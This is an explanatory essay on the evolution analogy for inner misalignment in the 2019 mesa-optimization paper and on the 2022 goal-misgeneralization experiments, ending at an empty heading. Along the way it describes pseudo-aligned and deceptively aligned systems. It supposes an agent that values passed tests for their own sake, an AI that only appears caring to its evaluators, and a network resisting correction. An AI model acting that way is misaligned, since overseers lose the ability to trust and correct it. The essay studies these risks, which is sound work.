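# Evolution as the example of inner misalignment in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019)

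## What did the 2019 paper use evolution to show?

Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the goal that a training process rewards and the goal that the trained system pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced most of the terms used to discuss this problem. Its best-known illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but it produced people who care about many other things. Training an AI system might similarly produce a system that pursues goals other than the one rewarded.

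Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a score, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters to improve it. Gradient descent runs the network on some examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. The finished network scores well on the training examples, but the developers mostly don't know how it does so.

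### Optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A program that compares many routes across a city and keeps the shortest is an optimizer. A bottle cap holds water in reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it does no searching. A person did the searching earlier, by considering various shapes and choosing one that works. By this definition, most image classifiers are closer to the bottle cap than to the route planner, because gradient descent tuned them to make few errors and they apply that tuning.

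Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally, and its behavior can't settle the question. This is an awkward definition to choose when researchers have trouble seeing inside their own systems, but Hubinger defended it on the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that two networks can act identically throughout training, one by searching for ways to reach a goal and the other by following rules of thumb, and then act very differently in new situations. Predicting which of them training will produce requires asking which internal process is simpler or easier for gradient descent to reach, and a definition based on behavior doesn't help answer that.

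Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). A mesa-optimizer is a whole network that runs a search algorithm, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

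With two optimizers in play, there are several objectives to keep apart:

- The base objective is the criterion by which the base optimizer selects, for example the expected reward.
- The mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. No programmer writes it down. It is whatever criterion happened to give good results in training.
- The behavioral objective is the one an observer would infer from watching the system act.

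Almost anything has a behavioral objective in a thin sense (a bottle cap's, for example, is to behave like a bottle cap), so finding one proves little about whether a system has a mesa-objective. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. They plainly behaved as if they were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that they contained mostly heuristics, with little search and no very coherent mesa-objective. Training had selected those heuristics because they won games, which is enough to explain why the agents seemed to be trying to win.

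The terms also split the problem of building an AI that does what its makers intend. Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and the programmers' intentions. Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The inner kind can fail because training never inspects the mesa-objective. Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. If the mesa-optimizer is perfectly good at pursuing its own objective, then

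$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right].$$

In the left-hand expression, the base optimizer picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. In the right-hand one, this policy is the one that does best on the mesa-objective. $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects selection only through the actions it leads to, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions in training get the same score.

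Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A system trains by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and the training data favors neither. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the trained system might go to the blue door, fail to cope with the maze at all, or navigate skilfully to the red objects every time. In the last case the system was pseudo-aligned, because its objective matched the base objective on the training data but differed from it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this case because the system keeps its skill in the new maze but doesn't pursue the intended goal. This was a thought experiment in 2019; researchers ran real experiments of this general kind in 2022.

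### How evolution fits the terms

Soon after these definitions, Hubinger and colleagues illustrate them with evolution, an example from "a different domain". Natural selection is the base optimizer. The base objective is, "to a first approximation", inclusive genetic fitness, meaning an organism's success in spreading copies of its genes, including the copies that its relatives carry. Human brains are the mesa-optimizers, because people consider options and choose among them. The mesa-objective is whatever people base their choices on, and it isn't fitness, since hardly anyone cares how common their gene variants are in the population. When people pursue their own objectives in new ways, they can do very badly in terms of fitness. The paper cites a decision not to have children, but only as a "possible example".

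The evolution example illustrates only inner alignment. It has no counterpart to outer alignment because natural selection had no programmers whose intentions the fitness criterion could capture well or badly.

The passage contrasts humans with plants. Natural selection shaped both for fitness, but a plant isn't trying to achieve anything. It carries out heuristics that selection settled in advance. Scott Alexander illustrates the difference in his popular account of the paper, Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). A rule such as "detect light, then grow toward it" is a complete behavior. Natural selection also gave Alexander hunger, but he had to work out that he could deal with it by opening the fridge and eating some Swiss cheese.

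Heuristics can also fail in new surroundings. Alexander imagines an insect with the rule "mate with anything that has a red dot on it", which would try to mate with a Japanese flag. But the insect can only do what its rule dictates. A planner with the wrong goal can use all its ingenuity to pursue it, including through behavior with no precedent in its evolutionary past, such as building computers, an example Hubinger and colleagues mention.

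Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that people spend much of the day on something like autopilot, as when he jumps at a loud noise. Hubinger replied that searching through every option before acting would take far too much computation, so a person might run on heuristics most of the time and use search and planning to revise them. On that view, humans meet the definition as long as they search some of the time. Hubinger thought they clearly do, though he said he didn't know what algorithm the brain really runs.

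### Why a varied environment might favor optimizers

If plants do well enough with rules of thumb, it isn't obvious why selection would ever produce a planner. Hubinger and colleagues answer with a small model that measures optimization power in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

Suppose an environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which demands a completely different policy. The base optimizer has a total of $P$ bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Let $x$ be the number of bits that the learned system contributes by its own search, in whatever situation it finds itself. Building a system capable of that much search uses up $f(x)$ of the base optimizer's bits. The rest, $P - f(x)$, goes into tuning the system's behavior directly, and this tuning has to be shared out over all $N$ situations.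 The base optimizer then settles on the $x$ that gives the most optimization per situation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \quad \text{subject to } f(x) \le P.$$

The base optimizer has to build the capacity to search only once for it to help in all $N$ situations, whereas tuning directly for one situation helps only in that one. An extra bit of search is therefore worth having if it takes fewer than $N$ bits to build, which is more likely when $N$ is large.

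The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from Hubinger and colleagues, who leave $f$ unspecified. Take $f(x) = x^2$, so that each further bit of search uses more of the budget $P$ than the last, and let $P = 10{,}000$. Without the constraint, the best value is $x = N/2$. The constraint caps $x$ at 100, because $100^2$ uses the whole budget.

| Situations ($N$) | Best $x$ | Direct tuning per situation | Total per situation | Learned system's share | Total with no internal search |
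|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 40% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 (the cap) | 0 | 100 | 100% | 10 |

Internal search is barely worth using when there are ten situations, but it provides all the optimization when there are a thousand. A system without it would then get a tenth as much optimization in each situation.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that because the real world is so varied, selection can do only a little optimizing for each situation a plant might face, and the plant's policies stay simple. An animal with a nervous system can do part of the optimizing itself, using information from its immediate surroundings. They make a similar comparison between games. A short list of rules plays perfect tic-tac-toe, so a search would add nothing, but the best chess and Go programs at the time used a search procedure that their programmers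 had built in.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and much of the result depends on the assumption that each situation needs its own policy. If one rule of thumb works in hundreds of situations, direct tuning is diluted much less and the case for search weakens. The paper also says that $N$ is vague, since there are several ways to divide an environment into situations. The model assumes that $f(x)$ doesn't depend on $N$ because search is a general method that looks much the same everywhere, which the paper considers only roughly true. The model also leaves out whether a gradual process can reach a search algorithm. Half of such an algorithm may be useless, in which case small improvements won't lead to a whole one. At best, then, the model gives a reason to expect some pull toward optimizers in varied environments,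 but it doesn't cover what those optimizers would aim for.

### Where the example came from, and how much weight it bears

Wei Dai had already made the comparison on 31 December 2003, in a message to the mailing list SL4 that began "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" Dai, who later reposted it as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, cited birth control and rich societies with birth rates below replacement, and concluded that a superintelligence would easily get around any desires its makers had built into it. Hardly anyone took up the idea. Dai thinks that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that supported the 2019 paper, probably reinvented it around 2016.

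Arbital's *Optimization daemons* probably dates from the same year, according to the wiki history by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom in *Mesa-Optimization*. *Risks from Learned Optimization* cites the article as the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. A "daemon" is an optimizer that forms inside a system under heavy optimization pressure, and the article's "classic example" is natural selection producing human brains. The article also describes a later step that the 2019 passage leaves out. At first, the brains' goals fit well enough with reproduction. Then humans began to share ideas and their abilities grew rapidly, and in the changed circumstances pursuing those goals no longer reliably led to reproduction.

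Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, was using the word "daemon" by 2018. In his post *Open question* (2018), a daemon is an algorithm that predicts well for its own reasons, perhaps because it has inferred that only good predictors survive. It may stop predicting well when conditions change. He suspected that realistic learning procedures "like human evolution" could produce daemons, but wrote that he didn't know whether the problem was real.

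Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term "daemon". In a footnote, they call the daemon framework "potentially misleading" and observe that the term grew out of discussions about humans and evolution, and so carries anthropomorphic connotations. Dai's message, in which genes build brains "in the hope that" the brains will stay friendly, shows how easily people slip into such language on this topic. Their replacement, "mesa-optimizer", refers to an algorithm and doesn't suggest a being with intentions, but they kept evolution as an example.

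"Risks from Learned Optimization" does not expect its evolution analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". Another footnote, to the sentence about inclusive genetic fitness, concedes that the real situation with evolution is more complicated. It offers the comparison as a way to convey the paper's main ideas, calls it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and refers the reader to more careful arguments later in the paper. Later arguments on both sides often omit this caveat.

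Humans are an existence proof, a single case showing that a search process with no foresight can produce an optimizer whose objective differs from the criterion of the search. The case doesn't show how often this happens, and it applies to gradient descent only as far as gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter, so the hedge "to some extent" seems about right.

Hubinger and colleagues still use evolution in their later arguments. They return to it at least six times in the body of the paper, including where they discuss diverse environments and where they explain why a learned objective might be a stand-in for the real one. They do so partly because they had few other examples. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they doubted that anyone could tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because researchers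 lacked tools to look inside it and a precise general definition of "optimizer". They deliberately offered theoretical considerations instead of machine learning examples, and in their conclusion they call the work "still only speculative".

Two years later, Hubinger told Filan that humans are mesa-optimizers "of a form", but "relatively non-central" ones, and not the example he would put first. He thought it was easy to make mistakes by focusing too much on evolution and forgetting that humans are not machine learning models. He still considered humans worth thinking about, because they were the only known case of a training process producing a highly intelligent and capable system.

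## Do the reasons humans diverged from fitness apply to machine learning?

Human evolution would be weak evidence about neural networks if people want things other than fitness because of some peculiarity of biology. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives several reasons why a learned objective might differ from the base objective, and illustrates some of them with human evolution. Most of these reasons require only a search process and a learned system with limited abilities, so they apply fairly well to machine learning. One depends on how genes build brains, and the paper says machine learning seems to differ in that respect.

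The reasons all concern proxies, which are goals that correlate with the base objective in training but can diverge from it later. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor, so the robot scores well at cleaning. Later it might discover that it can get dust faster from the soil in a potted plant.

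### Proxies save computation

A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury all help in the long run. Hubinger and colleagues give the extreme example of a child learning not to stub its toe. If the child cared only about spreading its genes, it would need to realize that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain does not need this reasoning.

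"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a process it calls pre-computation, in which the base optimizer finds proxies that tend to lead to a high score and the mesa-optimizer then pursues them directly. A system that pursues an imperfect proxy can outscore one that aims at the base objective and plans badly, if the proxy frees enough computation for better planning. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure toward proxies in complex environments, where there is more to work out and more proxies to choose from.

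Some older simulations support the idea. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), separated two things that most reinforcement learning experiments treat as one: the score by which the designer judges an agent, and the reward from which the agent learns. Call the score $F$ and the reward $R$. In evolutionary terms, $F$ corresponds to fitness and $R$ to an animal's inborn pleasures and pains. The best reward is then the one that leads to the highest score when an agent learns from it:

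$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right], \quad \text{where } h \text{ is the life history of an agent that learns from } R.$$

To find $R^*$, Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through a set of candidate rewards. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2018) notes that this method doesn't scale to larger problems. The best reward often wasn't $F$. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) says that a designer can benefit from giving limited agents goals different from the designer's own.

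Suppose, for example, that an agent can plan only three moves ahead, the nearest food is ten moves away, and $F$ counts the food it eats. Every plan the agent can consider scores zero, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. If it gets a reward for moving closer to food, it will eat and do better on $F$ than an agent that learns from $F$ itself. An agent with unlimited foresight would gain nothing from the substitute reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) presents well-designed internal rewards as a remedy for an agent's limits.

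These agents were programs, so pre-computation isn't unique to biology. But the researchers searched over rewards directly, whereas gradient descent adjusts parameters, so the simulations can't show that gradient descent would produce similar proxies inside a network. The simulations explain why selection might favor a proxy, but they don't measure how badly that proxy performs after a distribution shift.

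The argument probably applies more strongly to AI systems that need more reasoning to get from the base objective to the right action. A network that learns to add numbers has little use for a proxy for correct addition. An agent that spends days on a software project is more like the child, and could save a lot of effort by valuing passed tests for their own sake. Developers can also accidentally increase the pressure toward proxies. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing slow computation might make mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, but that any that did would be more likely to pursue proxies.

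Gradual search may give proxies a further advantage. To pursue a proxy, a system needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective through that proxy, it also needs a model of how the proxy affects the base objective, and this second model is useless until the first one works. A process of small improvements would therefore tend to build the first model earlier. This argument, which Hubinger and colleagues call informal, applies to both natural selection and gradient descent because both work in small steps. It concerns only which model develops first, and they allow that a system might become robustly aligned later in training.

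### Many objectives fit the same data

In the maze with red doors, the training data fitted two objectives equally well. Hubinger and colleagues call this unidentifiability, and they add a case in which it persists even though the base objective can be inferred from the data. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns the lamp on, and the base objective depends only on whether the lamp is on. The reward arrives ten seconds after the press, so it must come from the lamp. But a system whose objective is to press the button and one whose objective is to light the lamp will both press as often as they can, so they score the same.

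In the ancestral environment, people who wanted sex, food and healthy children behaved much like people who wanted to spread their genes would have, so there was little selection for wanting to spread one's genes. This reason for the divergence doesn't depend on genes or brains, so it carries over to machine learning almost unchanged.

It is less clear how likely training is to produce a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that most high-scoring mesa-optimizers will be pseudo-aligned, because for each robustly aligned objective there are many pseudo-aligned ones that fit the data equally well. That follows if every possible system is equally likely, but gradient descent reaches some kinds of network far more easily than others. If networks with the intended objective were among the easy ones to reach, the number of alternatives wouldn't matter much. The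 paper does argue that simplicity usually favors a proxy, because there are so many proxies that several will probably be simpler than the intended objective. Nobody has a general way to check whether this is true for a particular network.

Unlike natural selection, developers can also address the problem by adding training situations in which the candidate objectives lead to different actions, such as a room with a second switch for the lamp. Researchers tried this in the 2022 experiments.

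### DNA as an information funnel

Early humans could see food and feel pain, so their brains could form simple concepts of both from sensory input. They could not perceive DNA or learn how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To make them care about fitness, the genome would have had to supply an entire model of it, and natural selection could specify the brain only through what Hubinger and colleagues call the "information funnel of DNA". They say that machine learning seems to differ from biological evolution here, because gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters directly and the training data often contains plenty of information about the objective.

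*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a post about aligning language models using ordinary training methods, treats this as the most important difference. Selection had no way to change the genome so that people would value fitness more, because people had no concept of fitness to attach the value to. A language model learns some concept of kindness from human writing, so training could in principle strengthen the model's tendency to act on it.

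One commenter replied that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbors'. The count is a very good stand-in for fitness. If the lack of a usable concept had been the main obstacle, people today should plan above all for many grandchildren, and mostly they don't. The commenter found it slightly pleasant to picture a couple of grandchildren and unpleasant to picture a hundred, and was more strongly motivated from day to day by wanting to read books. The commenter then listed what else might have stood in the way, and whether each obstacle exists in machine learning:

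- Thinking takes time. It may not have been worth an early human's while to work out that a friendship in the tribe would eventually mean more grandchildren. AI systems also have limited computation for planning.
- Early humans may not have been clever enough for such long-range plans. That holds for AI systems too, though perhaps less so in future.
- Natural selection adapts whatever machinery already exists. The commenter was unsure here but wouldn't be surprised if training often did the same.
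- Genes influence goals by a long and complicated route, so some changes of goal may be out of reach. A network's parameters are much closer to the concepts it uses, which makes this obstacle weaker in machine learning.

The post's author answered that having a concept is only one of several requirements. People would also have had to act on plans for more grandchildren and do better as a result, and their genes would have had to influence how strongly they were inclined to act on such plans.

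The grandchildren example seems to show that the information funnel is only part of the explanation. It doesn't show that people who planned for grandchildren would have had more of them, which the commenter thought probable but couldn't demonstrate. If they planned poorly, they may well have had fewer, and pre-computation would again be the explanation.

### Is a lifetime the better comparison?

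Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that natural selection and AI training have different structures. Selection shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuitry but didn't act directly on human values, which each person forms through learning over a lifetime. Selection takes one small step per generation and can't correct what anyone learns in between. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. To repeat this, Pope argues, an AI developer would have to make the obviously dangerous choice to build a learner whose internal reward had nothing to do with human values and then leave it to run unsupervised.

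Pope also rejects the usual story in which humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then met contraception after a distribution shift. People alive today never lived in that environment. Pope argues that a modern person is a new training run of much the same learning system on different data, so it isn't surprising that the resulting behavior is different. This differs from a trained network failing in a new situation, where the same network has moved from one setting to another.

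Steven Byrnes proposed an alternative comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability. Byrnes compares natural selection to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the thinking adult to the trained system.

Byrnes was mainly forecasting that people would design the learning algorithm themselves, as they always had, and that a human-level system would probably need to keep learning while it worked on a problem. People did design the algorithms behind today's language models, but these models usually work through new problems with their parameters fixed, using methods that nobody wrote. That is closer to the evolutionary picture than Byrnes expected. He didn't offer the lifetime comparison as reassurance,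 and wrote that there are "very difficult inner alignment problems in both cases".

One reason to agree with him comes from a commenter in the thread *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, who observes that people's values differ both from what would maximize their genetic fitness and from what would maximize their own future reward. Most people would refuse a device that gave them constant pleasure if using it meant a relative would die, even though their reward circuitry would register an enormous gain. So learning within a lifetime also produces goals that differ from the reward that shaped them.

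Pope's objection still gives reason to find the human case less alarming. People's values are usually closely related to what they found rewarding as they grew up, and much less to gene frequencies. AI training seems more like a lifetime of learning than like natural selection, because it adjusts the network itself at every step. If so, one should expect a narrower mismatch, like the one between people's values and what they found rewarding.

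### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala raises a more basic objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He imagines breeding moths for a light color, starting with 100 moths in which the light version of a gene has a frequency of 60%. He breeds all of the lightest moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In the next generation the frequency is 67.5%, and if each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light version has a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness numbers measure how strong that selection was, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness.

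Sotala thinks the same description fits nature, where the favored trait keeps changing. Soot from English factories gave dark moths better camouflage than light ones, and cleaner air later reversed this. Some bacteria benefit from making a toxin and its antidote until all their surviving rivals are immune, after which making the toxin wastes energy. An AI developer can keep the criterion fixed, so Sotala would expect AI systems to stick to what training selected them for more reliably than organisms do.

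He argues further that people still want most of what selection made them want. People were already limiting the number of children they had before contraception. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had nor wanted children. On this view, selection favored caring about children along with many other things, and people still weigh them against each other much as foragers did.

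Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, accepted most of this biology in a comment on Sotala's post but still defended the analogy. He argued that a changing target is normal in reinforcement learning with several agents. In training for the board game Go, a tactic that beats weak early opponents stops working once they learn to answer it, but the criterion is still to win. A breeder can pick any moth color and make fitness depend on it, but in the wild a color spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in whatever surroundings they have. Gao also thought the argument holds even if people haven't acquired strange new desires, because their old desires lead to different results in a new environment.

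In reply, Sotala separated two versions of the argument. He agreed with the weak version, that a goal which served some purpose in training may stop serving it when circumstances change. He rejected the strong version, that human history gives good reason to expect AI behavior to become almost unrecognizable. Gao thought the weak version was worrying enough, because an abstract desire doesn't specify any particular action. People have always feared death and cared about others, but for most of history they didn't know how to eradicate a disease. Once they understood how diseases worked, the same desires led them to wipe out smallpox, which must have looked as if they had suddenly acquired a new goal.

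Gao seems more convincing on whether the analogy holds, and Sotala on how much it proves. Sotala also suggests, more hopefully, that training an AI to care about human values resembles evolution selecting people to care about children, a concern that has lasted well. This would be good news if training could select for caring itself, but an AI that wants to look caring to whoever scores it may behave the same way.

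Others argue that humans are a success by natural selection's own standard. The dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* discusses Jacob Cannell's case that, if one counts copies of human genes, "humans are enormously successful". But pseudo-aligned systems can also do well on the base objective, so a large population doesn't show that humans are aligned with fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, looks at motives instead. He asks whether readers would give up their enjoyment of everything they see to have more descendants, as a real fitness maximizer would, and whether any reluctance they feel comes from calculating how many offspring they would have. He grants that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have produced such a change already. That explains why people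 do fairly well by the standard of fitness, but it doesn't mean that fitness is what they care about.

### What the human case adds

If people cared only about preserving their genes, the closest machine learning parallel would be a network that cared only about preserving its own parameters. Such a network would have obvious reasons to resist correction, so human evolution would then be a more frightening precedent than it is now. It is a bit strange, then, to treat it as bad news in itself that people care about other things.

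Some details of human evolution are mildly reassuring. People who set themselves on fire left fewer descendants, and people today strongly want to avoid it. Selection also often punished murder, and most people find it very hard to kill someone. But that reluctance is weaker when the method is unlike anything in the ancestral environment, such as a drone strike. Someone who already accepts that training constrains behavior only in the situations it covers will probably learn little more from the fact that humans don't maximize fitness.

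The LessWrong post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* attacks the inference more directly. As the post presents it, the argument is that natural selection is like a loss function (the score that training reduces), humans don't want to minimize that loss, and so AI systems won't want to minimize theirs. The post objects that selection produces a genome, which is a recipe for many brains, while training produces one particular network. It argues that because genes failed to fix an abstract goal in every adult, we can conclude at most that developers couldn't align an AI by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which nobody is trying to do.

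The post accepts that the human case shows inner misalignment is possible, which is about all that Hubinger and colleagues claimed for it. It also compares relying on the analogy to predicting a war's casualties from the average of all past wars. A forecaster might start from that average, but would drop it on learning who was fighting and with what weapons. Similarly, researchers can now train networks, change their environments and watch what they do, and even poor evidence of that kind bears more directly on AI than anything about early humans.

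A defender of the analogy can accept nearly all of this. On the most modest view, evolution is useful because it draws attention to features that AI training might share, such as selection by behavior alone, limited computation and several goals that fit the same data. Researchers can then test, without referring to evolution, whether a given training run has those features and how they affect the resulting network.

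## What did the 2022 experiments on goal misgeneralization show?

Two papers in 2022 reported networks that kept their skills in new situations but used them to pursue the wrong goal, although the reward in training had been correct. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The experiments show that it happens and that more varied training often prevents it, but not that the networks were mesa-optimizers. They also give little evidence of how common the failure is when nobody sets out to produce it.

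### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an early version of which circulated in 2021. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

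When researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. The coin had always been at that end during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards, as had the two objectives in the 2019 thought experiment with red doors.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its score has to be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often the agent would hit an invisible coin, and found that it hit a visible one slightly more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a cruder baseline, a program that only moved right or jumped right at random. It got the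 coin in 55.50% of levels, and a trained agent got it in 59.13%. They thought the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck could explain the gap. So the coin seems to have attracted the agent only weakly, if at all.

Langosco and colleagues also looked separately at the agent's two parts, an "actor" that picks the moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

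The critic had learned something like "be at the wall" and the actor something like "move right". Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". This loosely resembles the human case, where there are gaps between fitness, inborn rewards and people's values.

The failure was easy to reduce in this game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

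### Telling a wrong goal from a broken agent

A network that does badly in a new situation may simply have stopped working. To separate this from goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behavior. Under the "agent" explanation, the system acts to score well on some reward function. Under the "device" explanation, it follows a fixed rule that links what it observes to what it does. For a path $\tau$ that the system takes through its environment, they calculate how probable the path is under each:

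$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and the second over possible rules $d$. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in the new environment but the agent explanation still fits its paths better on average.

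The researchers tested the calculation on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. One script went straight to the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave the agent explanation a probability above 99.9%. Another script followed a single fixed route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and the agent explanation got about 7%. The method worked as intended, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge from the agent's behavior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition of goal misgeneralization "semi-formal" because it doesn't specify how low a "low" reward has to be.

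The distinction matters partly because the usual remedies for incompetence can backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a planner with one component that predicts the results of actions and another that scores those results. Better predictions normally make the planner more reliable, but if the scoring is wrong, they make it better at reaching the wrong results.

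The definition concerns only behavior, so it identifies a behavioral objective in the 2019 paper's sense. Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

### Corners, keys and colors

Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in several mazes. In one, a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese in different places within a region around the corner. To their surprise, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A little variety may have helped less than it did in CoinRun because the cheese, unlike the random coins there, never appeared in the far parts of the maze during training.

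Another maze contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In testing the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory, which only showed what it had already collected.

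The experiment with keys and chests is probably the closest to the evolution example, because a key, like food, is useful only as a means to something else. Langosco and colleagues make this comparison when they explain why agents learn proxies, writing that people care more about "proxy goals, such as food or love" than about the number of their descendants. They expect a learner to pick up a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. An early human could find food every day but had to wait years for a child, and the agent likewise came across keys more often than it opened chests. They offer this as a possible reason for the hoarding but didn't test it separately. The explanation fits the simulations of substitute rewards by Singh and colleagues, which they cite.

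In a third maze, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way, so color seemed to matter more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked into this result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most of their agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green instead, many agents chose it. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow shows up in both red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. A green line would be much easier to detect for an agent that relied on the green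 channel than for one that relied on the red.

The channel an agent used was arbitrary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could change an agent's preference by changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. But the channel explanation accounted for only part of the variation, and a few agents behaved in ways that nobody could have predicted from the others. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

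In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects it had never seen together. Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of the earlier result. The earlier preference for color is therefore specific to one training setup rather than a general law of how networks form goals.

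The agents' choices were still fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. In 89.73% of pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some of their attraction to features of the first. A simple model of how training changes the value of each feature could predict many of these preferences in advance, including those of agents trained in two stages when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents trained in one. They ran each agent's training only once and used a single type of network, so it isn't clear how far these results generalize.

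### Examples beyond reinforcement learning

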